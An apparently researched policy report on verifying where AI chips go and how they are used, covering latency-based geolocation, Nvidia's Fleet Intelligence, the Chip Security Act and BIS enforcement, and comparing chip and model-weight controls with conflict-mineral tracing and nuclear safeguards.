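How useful it is to time a chip's replies depends on geography. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light takes more than 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be in Hong Kong. But if the server were in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds could be in a large part of southern China. The reply would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule China out.

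Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. Server density also matters. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026) reports locating B200 chips to within 79 km where servers were close together, but V100s, an older model, only to within 298 km where the nearest server was further away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which compares the delays with past measurements for each server and picks the most likely location. This can give a smaller area, but it is an estimate and not a physical limit.

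A quick reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one may only mean that whoever controls the connection has added delay. A rule that required officials to prove a chip was in China would therefore be hard to enforce using reply times. A more practical rule would make owners show that their chips are near an approved server, and officials would investigate any chip that didn't reply in time.

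The method cannot locate a chip that is in a crate, in a warehouse or switched off. A server that goes to China before anyone installs it never responds, and officials would notice only if a registry listed it. Some chips don't respond for innocent reasons, because they have failed or the customer has delayed construction. But at the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace fewer than nine a week, so failures alone would not explain why 2,000 chips all did not respond for a month.

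An unusually fast connection can also make a chip seem closer than it is if the system estimates distance from typical internet delays, although no signal can travel faster than light. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements, and someone who extracted a chip's key could impersonate the chip from another location. Placing more servers near risky borders and registering a site for each chip would make deception harder.

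Avellar and Grunewald, who want manufacturers to build the network, estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about the price of 350 H100s at $35,000 each. Researchers disagree about how soon the method could work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years and expects relatively low precision. Avellar and Grunewald, writing a year later, estimate about one year and point to a simple version that already works on H100s.

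### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. A small program that customers install on their servers sends Nvidia data on each chip's power use, temperature, workload and faults. It also estimates location from signal delay, about as precisely as ordinary internet location services do, according to Tom's Hardware.

On newer chips, the software also checks the chip's identity every day or on request. The chip measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with its key, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. According to Nvidia's technical description, this check covers only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but does not run this check on them. Hopper chips account for much of the alleged smuggling so far. The H100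 prototype suggests that Nvidia could extend the check to them.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. The tool's data would support BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000.

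The requirement covers only foreign neoclouds, so it leaves out many potential diverters, such as traders who pose as ordinary American companies, as the Gatekeeper buyers allegedly did. Customers run the software themselves and can stop it, and Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could stop selling to a customer who refused, but this would do little to one who had already bought enough chips and sent them on. Fleet Intelligence should be most useful for clearing honest operators quickly, which would leave inspectors more time for the rest.

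### Who uses the chips, and for what

A chip's location doesn't reveal who controls it. Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address and accounts. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also identify the people who ultimately own the buyer and check all the names against US sanctions and export blacklists. Exporters can do much of this with commercial databases, but the results are only as reliable as the company records in them. A check before the sale also can't detect a change of ownership a year later.

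Accredited auditors could review whether exporters had made these checks. An exporter might still leave a problematic customer out of its reports. BIS could reduce this risk by automatically comparing the reports with licences and shipping records, which would reveal any large buyer with no customer check on file.

How customers use the chips is the hardest thing to check. An auditor can compare a customer's stated purpose with its business, and might ask why a small biology laboratory needs thousands of chips, but a front company with a suitable business description would pass. Some of the most dangerous work, such as designing biological weapons, may also need too little computing power to attract attention.

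Cloud companies' billing records offer firmer evidence of how much computing a customer did. An auditor can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the average share of that speed used and the running time in seconds. A thousand chips that can each perform a thousand trillion operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10^24 operations. That is 1% of the 10^26 threshold in the abandoned control on model weights.

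When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, BIS had no general limit on rented computing power for auditors to check. The November 2026 remote-access rule, section 744.24, created one, but it applies to capacity rather than total work. Renting 1,000 H100s for a day provides as many operations as renting 100 for ten days, yet only the first rental exceeds the threshold. An audit under the rule must therefore find the largest number of chips that covered customers had at the same time. To catch customers who split their rentals, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

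Software can sometimes recognise the type of work without reading the customer's data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Applying the rule's exception for recommender systems also requires distinguishing between kinds of AI training, because training software to rank videos is AI training too.

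Electricity use is a cruder signal. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A climate simulation can draw the same steady power, and Ansari found no published study of how often someone relying on power readings alone would mistake one for the other.

Chips could eventually record the operations they perform. H100s already have counters for this, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and they aren't secure against someone who controls the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

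### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but by 4 December neither chamber had voted on the final bill.

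The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. As far as practicable, it must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and Commerce would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

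The bill doesn't require signal-delay checks, so Commerce could accept site audits, inventories or other methods instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill mentions "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the practical point is sound, because an operator who knows an audit's date can prepare for it, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Commerce could add that requirement in its own rules.

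In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that some form of tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

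In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded that signal-delay checks would also be the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### What BIS can check itself

Any of these systems will produce alarms that someone has to follow up, and BIS has had few people to do so. In 2023, a single BIS export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone now has 117 approved data-centre projects, so an officer who visited two a week would need more than a year to visit each once.

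The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. That would fund the whole agency, including licensing, so it can't be compared directly with the $55 million BIS had for export enforcement in 2024. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency's technology as outdated and think even the full amount would not be enough. They therefore prefer checks that companies or auditors can carry out and BIS can review. The weakness is that exporters and chip owners would supply much of the evidence about themselves.

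Paying informants may be another inexpensive way to extend BIS's reach. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects because of their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval. A penalty as large as Applied Materials' $252 million would bring a reward of $25 million to $76 million, more than most warehouse managers or sales clerks could expect to gain by staying quiet.

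### Objections to tracking

Some customers do not want a supplier, or the US government, to know where their chips are and how busy they are. A simple delay check reveals little beyond a chip's identity and rough location. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including workload and faults, so the objection is stronger against that tool than against delay checks. Nvidia has published the tool's code so that customers can see what it sends and check for hidden functions, but publishing the code doesn't give them a version that reports only location.

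Nvidia itself objected on security grounds, saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that a back door is hidden, whereas the owner would control this software and could see what it did, and that the software would use channels Nvidia already has for managing chips. This addresses the concern about secrecy, but any program that communicates with the outside adds some risk. The software also conflicts with RAND's level 5 protection for model weights, because chips on a network with no outside connection could not answer a landmark server and would need inspections instead.

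Foreign buyers' fear of remote shut-off is partly about what Congress might do next. The Action Fund quotes a clause saying that nothing in the present bill requires a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Under the bill, officials who located a smuggled chip in Shenzhen could not disable it. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before it could connect, so the buyers' fear has some basis.

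American companies could also lose sales if buyers choose suppliers who don't require tracking or if extra checks delay orders. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the November licensing rules were time-consuming for honest customers who had already passed screening. He also said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. Verification might therefore recover some sales that blanket licensing would delay, but only if BIS counts it in a customer's favor, which it has not yet promised to do.

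China objects to chip tracking on security and political grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, after American lawmakers had called for tracking. During the Megaspeed affair in November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the spying allegations as baseless and accused Washington of using the crisis as a pretext for a blockade, according to ynet. American supporters of tracking can answer that its purpose is to find chips that should not be in China at all. That answer is less persuasive to a Chinese company with licensed H200s, because American officials could learn about its lawful data centre from a check run from the United States.

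## How does checking chips and weights differ from checking minerals?

Conflict-mineral rules concern where a metal came from and who earned money from it, not what the buyer later does with it. A company that traces its tantalum, for example, does not have to tell anyone how busy its factories are. Chip controls concern where a chip went, who uses it and for what. With weights, an investigator wants to know who has a copy and, if a suspicious new model appears, what its developer built it from.

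The table compares the three goods on six points. The comparison is inferred from the rules and cases in each trade, not taken from an established classification.

| Point | Tin, tantalum and tungsten | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Where did the ore come from, and who earned money from it? | Where did the chip go, and who uses it? | Who has a copy, and where did this model come from? |
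| Individual identity | None in the metal; a tag identifies only the bag | A serial number and a secret key in each chip | None, since copies are identical unless the owner adds a watermark |
| Mixing | Routine at exporters and smelters | Chips stay separate, but many customers can share their computing power | Further training alters a copy; distillation produces new weights |
| Quantities must balance | Yes, and a surplus is suspicious | Yes, and a shortage is suspicious | No, because a copy leaves the original in place |
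| When the check happens | Mostly up to the smelter | From the order until the chip is obsolete | Before a theft; afterwards only ancestry tests help |
| Gain from looking away | The smelter gets cheaper ore | The chip or server maker gets another sale | The developer loses from theft but saves time and money on security |

### Mixing and counting

Reuters reports that smuggled Congolese coltan is virtually impossible to trace once it is mixed with Rwandan ore. Smelting then removes most of the remaining chemical clues to its origin. A chip, by contrast, can still be identified by its key after any number of sales. The closest equivalent of smelting in AI is probably distillation, which leaves investigators no copied weights to match.

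Mineral schemes have developed several ways to cope with mixing. Merket, Elnour and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning upstream and downstream agendas*, a German-funded study of 27 digital tracing systems, describe four:

- **Identity preservation** keeps material from one certified site apart from everything else, all the way to the buyer.
- **Segregation** lets firms mix material from different approved sites, but not with anything else. ITSCI's tagging works this way.
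- **Mass balance** lets firms mix certified and uncertified material, as long as they do not sell more as certified than they bought.
- **Certificate trading** separates the claim from the material. A buyer pays for a certificate showing that someone, somewhere, produced the same amount responsibly.

Under mass balance, a refiner that buys 60 tonnes of certified metal and 40 tonnes of other metal can sell 60 tonnes as certified, whichever mine each shipment came from. The responsible mines still get their sales. The same rule would make no sense for chips, because a distributor could send 40 of its 100 servers to a barred laboratory and truthfully report that 60% were in authorised hands. An export licence covers particular goods going to a particular user, so only identity preservation suits chips. It is also much easier to achieve with chips than with ore.

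Rented computing power is more like ore, because the operations a data centre performs carry no mark showing which customer ordered them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a balance test called compute accounting, in which an inspector estimates all the computing a site has done and checks how much of it the declared uses account for. If 10,000 chips are available for a 30-day month, the site has 7.2 million chip-hours. If customers' records account for 6.5 million and the chips were idle for another 500,000, the remaining 200,000 would equal about 278 chips running all month for an undeclared customer. Real accounts would be less exact, partly because some training jobs repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model strictly needs.

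Inspectors can count both ore and chips, but they look for a surplus of ore and a shortage of chips. When smugglers pass off ore as the product of an approved mine, the mine appears to produce too much. Global Witness found that in early 2021, officials at Lubuhu, in eastern Congo, tagged about 15 times as much tin ore as local production could explain. A shortage appears when smugglers take chips out of an approved data centre. Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites.

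The ways of hiding a discrepancy are also opposite. Bloomberg reports that UN experts accused Rwandan authorities of inflating the country's production figures to disguise smuggled ore. Inflated figures hide a surplus by raising the amount of ore expected. The Super Micro defendants allegedly hid a shortage with dummy servers. An ore inspector therefore needs an independent estimate of what a mine can produce, while a chip inspector needs a reliable list of what a site received and a way to recognise fakes.

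Neither kind of count would reveal a theft of weights. If a developer keeps a model on 500 servers and a thief copies it from one of them, an inspector will still find 500 copies. Counting is useful only for tracking the chips that hold the weights or for detecting unusual amounts of outgoing data.

### How long a check has to last

Armed groups that tax coltan do so before it reaches a smelter. Tantalum from a mine with no links to conflict cannot become conflict tantalum later, so a reliable check at the smelter could settle its status permanently. The OECD's *Enhancing Resilience Through Traceability* acknowledges that tracing from mine to product is "neither feasible nor desirable in many circumstances".

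A legally held chip can be diverted at any time. A server that an honest company installs in Malaysia in 2026 can go to China in 2029 after a bankruptcy or a change of owner, and it may still be worth smuggling then. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, citing the Financial Times, reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 had roughly tripled in price in China, to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). Checks that ended after the first or second year would miss much of the period in which a chip is worth smuggling.

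Responsibility also becomes harder to enforce as chips pass from a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, to many smaller resellers. Avellar and Grunewald compare tracing chips through export documents with the chain-of-custody checks used for sustainable commodities. This comparison fits a chip's journey to the data centre much better than the years after it arrives.

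Weights may need protection for a shorter time, because newer models replace them, but a single lapse in that time is enough.

### Why traders want ore in and chips out

If the main buyers of tantalum insist on certificates, uncertified ore has to be sold to others at a lower price. A trader can therefore earn more by getting the ore into the certified channel, with a false tag if necessary. Restricted chips differ because barred buyers pay more for them, so a smuggler profits by taking chips out of the authorised channel. The smuggler still needs false papers to buy the chips, but wants to avoid checks after they arrive.

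Prices for the three metals other than gold mostly support the first half of this argument. Magistad (2011), in *Why Chinese Mineral Buyers are Eyeing Congo*, quoted a civil society leader in eastern Congo who said Chinese buyers had a virtual monopoly after Western companies withdrew. They were paying 20% to 30% less than the old price. Two years later, a US official said miners in a tagging scheme in South Kivu earned $4 a kilogram for tin ore, against $2 for uncertified ore, according to Engineering News' *Tin miners getting twice the price for certified DRC ore*. Tagging cost $300 to $500 a tonne, or 30 to 50 cents a kilogram. A tag that added $2 a kilogram was therefore worth at least four times its cost, whether or not it was genuine.

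These figures are old, and the official was defending an American law. Only about 150 mine sites were in the system, a tenth or less of those in the east. *Costs and Value of Due Diligence in Mineral Supply Chains*, an OECD paper (Gillard and Abelson, 2021), discusses better evidence from a 2020 survey of Congolese mines. Ore sold for more at mines that ITSCI had evaluated or the regional scheme had certified than at other mines. But this is only a correlation, and certified mines may be closer to the towns where traders buy.

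The price difference can also exist between countries. According to BGR, Germany's federal geological institute, Rwanda has since 2010 been the only country in the region whose tin, tantalum and tungsten have had almost unrestricted access to world markets. Congolese ore could therefore become easier to sell once it was in Rwanda, which gives smugglers a reason to take ore there even when they could find a buyer at home.

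Gold is an exception. People in the trade told Gillard and Abelson that unchecked gold sells for as much as gold from responsible mines, and informal traders sometimes pay more than the market price. Someone who wants to move illicit money across a border may overpay for gold because it holds a lot of value in a small space. Dealers can melt it and sell it almost anywhere.

The discount on the other metals isn't permanent either. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock* (2025) examines what happened to Congolese tin when US restrictions on Huawei set off panic buying among Chinese electronics makers. The buyers bypassed the certified channels, and the ore went to new destinations. The study estimates that trade became highly sensitive to price again, with a 1% price difference associated with a change of about 3.5% in the amount traded. It concludes that the certified trade had been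 a captive market until then. A discount on uncertified ore probably lasts only while too few other buyers are eager enough to compete for the ore.

Recent tantalum prices are harder to interpret. A trader quoted in Mining Weekly's *Prices of aerospace material tantalite hit two-year highs on Congo unrest* (2025) said that the fighting in Congo had made "legitimate tagged tantalite hard to come by". That scarcity should increase the value of a tag, but the war also threatened the total supply, so the rise in the market price does not show how much less a seller would have got for untagged ore.

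The evidence for chips is stronger. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, compares the server's prices in China and the United States. In late 2025 it cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States. By April it cost 7 million yuan, or about $1 million, in China and $550,000 in the United States. At a constant exchange rate, the premium rose from about 14% to 82%. Ignoring other costs, a smuggler could have broken even after losing one server in eight at the earlier prices and nearly half at the later ones.

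The four people who gave Reuters these prices linked the jump to tighter enforcement, including the Super Micro prosecution in March. They also mentioned strong demand for computing power, and the deadlock over H200 shipments had left Chinese companies with fewer alternatives. So enforcement probably explains only part of the rise. The size of the premium is also uncertain. It would be 100% with Reuters' US price, but TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives a US price of around $400,000 for Nvidia's own version of the B300 server, which would make it about 175%.

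The difference between the two markets therefore depends on whether the most eager buyers are inside or outside the authorised channel, rather than on whether the goods are minerals or electronics. In this respect, gold is more like chips than like tin.

Chips also earn smugglers far more for their size than tin ore does. A $450,000 premium on one B300 server equals the 2013 price difference on 225 tonnes of tin ore. That much ore fills a fleet of lorries, while the server fits in one crate, so inspectors who catch only large shipments will miss more of the money in chips than in tin.

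Stolen frontier weights have no comparable price. The two known leaks spread for free, and a government that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to sell it. The argument about opposite prices therefore can't be tested on weights.

### Who gains at the chokepoint

A smelter that doesn't check where its ore comes from can buy it for less, so it may keep much of the discount. Nvidia and the server makers gain only an extra sale at the ordinary price when they don't check their buyers. That sale may still be tempting when a customer such as Company-1 orders $2.5 billion of servers, and it may tempt a sales manager with a target more than it tempts their employer.

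A developer has no such reason to ignore the theft of its weights, because it would lose control of its most valuable product. But others would bear much of the harm, so an inspector of weights would probably find a firm that wants to keep thieves out but wants to spend less on security than the public might wish.

These incentives also make certification less attractive to owners of AI chips than to traders in tin and tantalum. A certificate gives the traders access to more buyers, but chip owners already have the chips and could sell them for more in China. A regulator therefore has to give chip owners a continuing reason to follow the rules, such as future supplies, repairs or the threat of prosecution. Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, but the prices suggest that this is not enough.

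### What carries over from minerals

**People can put labels on the wrong goods.** Global Witness found that 80% of the minerals tagged at Nzibira, in South Kivu, in the first quarter of 2021 came from mines that had not passed validation. Five years earlier, in March 2016, a consultant's findings had put the share at 97% or more. The Super Micro defendants allegedly mislabeled goods too, by moving stickers to dummy servers. Merket and colleagues warn that barcodes are also easy to duplicate or switch. The lesson not to rely on labels applies fully to chips, where inspectors can check the key instead, but less to weights, which have no outer label for a thief to move.

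**Transit countries.** Malaysia's role in the chip trade has resembled Rwanda's in coltan, in that restricted goods can pass through and continue under a more acceptable description. Both governments get some benefit, Rwanda from taxes on the trade and Malaysia from large investments in data centres. But Malaysia is investigating possible re-exports, while Rwanda denies that there is a problem. In both trades, comparing one country's exports with another's imports can expose gaps. Model weights can cross a border without a customs record. For weights, the closest equivalent to a transit country is a service that resells access to a model in a country where the developer does not offer it.

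Smelters in the Responsible Minerals Initiative pay for their own regular audits, so the auditors depend on the companies they audit. These audits cost roughly $6,000 to $7,000 on average, according to Gillard and Abelson, which would buy about a week of an auditor's time at an assumed rate of $1,000 a day. ITSCI says some smelters and mining companies also run their own tracing systems, which vary in how much information they publish. The same conflict of interest could arise with the accredited chip auditors that Avellar and Grunewald propose, if exporters can choose and pay them. BIS could reduce it by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself. Checks on weights have a similar problem, because a developer that commissions a private security assessment can decide whether anyone else sees it.

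A digital record can show who entered information and when, but not whether it was true. Merket and colleagues make this point about blockchains, which are shared records that are difficult to alter. If someone enters a false mine of origin, the blockchain preserves the false entry. A chip registry would have the same weakness unless inspectors compared it with actual chips. For model weights, a security policy is equivalent to a form, while having hired testers attempt a break-in is closer to an inspection.

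*Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts at a 2025 meeting thought mining had plenty of standards but few means of enforcing them. Global Witness estimates that more than 2,000 tonnes of smuggled conflict coltan have entered the supply chain despite all the schemes. Export controls on chips are stronger than most mineral rules because they carry criminal penalties, but an agency with one officer for a whole region can't often use them. A strong law against stealing weights would help only if the owner noticed the theft and could identify a thief within reach of a court.

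**Withdrawal from whole regions.** When checking individual suppliers is expensive, companies sometimes stop buying from everyone in the area. An analyst told Mining Weekly that many Western smelters no longer buy tantalum from the DRC or Rwanda and have turned to Burundi, Mozambique and Ethiopia. Nvidia reportedly responded similarly by pausing server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Withdrawing may prevent some diversion, but honest customers also lose their supply and have little reason to cooperate with checks. Developers do something similar when they refuse to serve a whole country.

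Some of the most useful ideas in the mineral trade don't apply to chips or weights, including mass balance and the hope that a single good check in the middle of the chain will be enough. But the OECD's advice to save full tracing for the most sensitive materials does suit chips, since officials could follow large orders closely and check small ones at random.

### Are nuclear safeguards a better model?

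Many researchers compare AI chips with uranium and plutonium instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the International Atomic Energy Agency a vital role model because it combines records of nuclear material with inspections, cameras, satellite images and tests for radioactive traces. These methods exposed discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and undeclared nuclear work in Iran in the early 2000s. The agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

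Ansari sees real similarities between chips and nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, need expensive facilities and come from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can count both. For a declared store of either, inspectors also need to check that everything is still there. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a better guide than mineral tagging for chips in a data centre.

Ansari argues that a chip's hardware protection can be breakable as long as breaking it leaves evidence, as with a nuclear seal. A state laboratory might be able to open a few chips and alter their circuits, but doing this to thousands would be too slow and expensive.

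The comparison is weaker when inspectors want to know how someone uses the chips. Uranium for most power reactors contains a few per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium for weapons usually contains about 90%, so an inspector can measure the difference. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and forbidden computations leave no such physical traces. Avellar and Grunewald recount that UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. The footage could show whether someone fired an engine, but footage of a data centre would look the same whether the servers were recommending videos or designing a weapon.

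*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes switching off chips wherever inspectors cannot check their use well enough. This would simplify inspection, but owners would lose the income from their chips, so few would accept it without a treaty, and no treaty on AI chips exists. The nuclear agency works with the consent of the states it inspects, whereas China has not agreed to American export controls and has no duty to open its data centres.

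Chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material, because they emit no telltale radiation. A large undeclared data centre is easier to find, because it uses a lot of power and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. After the failure in Iraq, the nuclear agency began to consider everything it knew about a country, not only the facilities on its list. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar approach for chips. This would mean comparing customs data, electricity use and black-market prices with what inspectors find at declared sites.

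The amount that matters is also less stable for chips. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power, while the physics of a nuclear weapon does not change. A limit that makes sense in 2026 may be too high by 2028.

Minerals remain the better comparison for chips before installation, when the chips pass through traders, freight companies and transit countries that have signed no agreement with the buyer's government. Nuclear safeguards are a better comparison once the chips are installed. Neither fits weights well, because a state can't account for copies as it accounts for plutonium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors may find it easy to confirm that a data centre can prevent the theft of its chips. Confirming that it can prevent the theft of its weights is much harder. The protection of military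 secrets is probably a closer model for weights than either minerals or nuclear safeguards.

### Paying an armed group and gaining a capability

The controls are also meant to prevent different harms, which affects how good a check has to be. At Rubaya, M23 raised at least $800,000 a month from coltan. Kitco's *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) adds that the rebels doubled diggers' wages to keep them at work, but also used forced labour to widen the roads. Each extra kilogram of taxed ore brings the group a little more money, so if a check stopped 90% of the trade and nothing else changed, M23's income from it would fall to about $80,000 a month. That would be a considerable success.

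Stopping 90% of chip smuggling would be valuable too, but the remainder might still be enough for a dangerous project. Of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate, 66,000 would remain. If one developer had all of these in one place, and each sustained 10^15 operations a second, together they could perform 10^26 operations in less than three weeks. Smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, so losing most of them would slow China's AI industry as a whole, but it would do less to stop a government that could gather the rest for one purpose.

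Partial success is even less useful with weights. If a developer stops nine thieves out of ten, the tenth still has the model and can make as many copies as there are chips to run them.

But the harm from a diverted chip is also less certain. Once M23 has taxed a kilogram of coltan, the group has its money, whatever the metal is used for. A smuggled H100 may only do harmless work, such as answering customer service questions. Those who favour strict chip controls are mostly trying to prevent harm that may happen later, on a scale that nobody can measure in advance.

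Mistakes in enforcement also harm different people. When buyers abandoned Congolese ore in 2011, miners with almost no savings lost their work, and researchers later linked the rules to more infant deaths. A false alarm about chips usually delays a data centre or costs a company a sale. This is a reason to accept more false alarms with chips than with minerals, and to require owners to show where their chips are, even though it would be unreasonable to require the same of a miner with a bag of ore.
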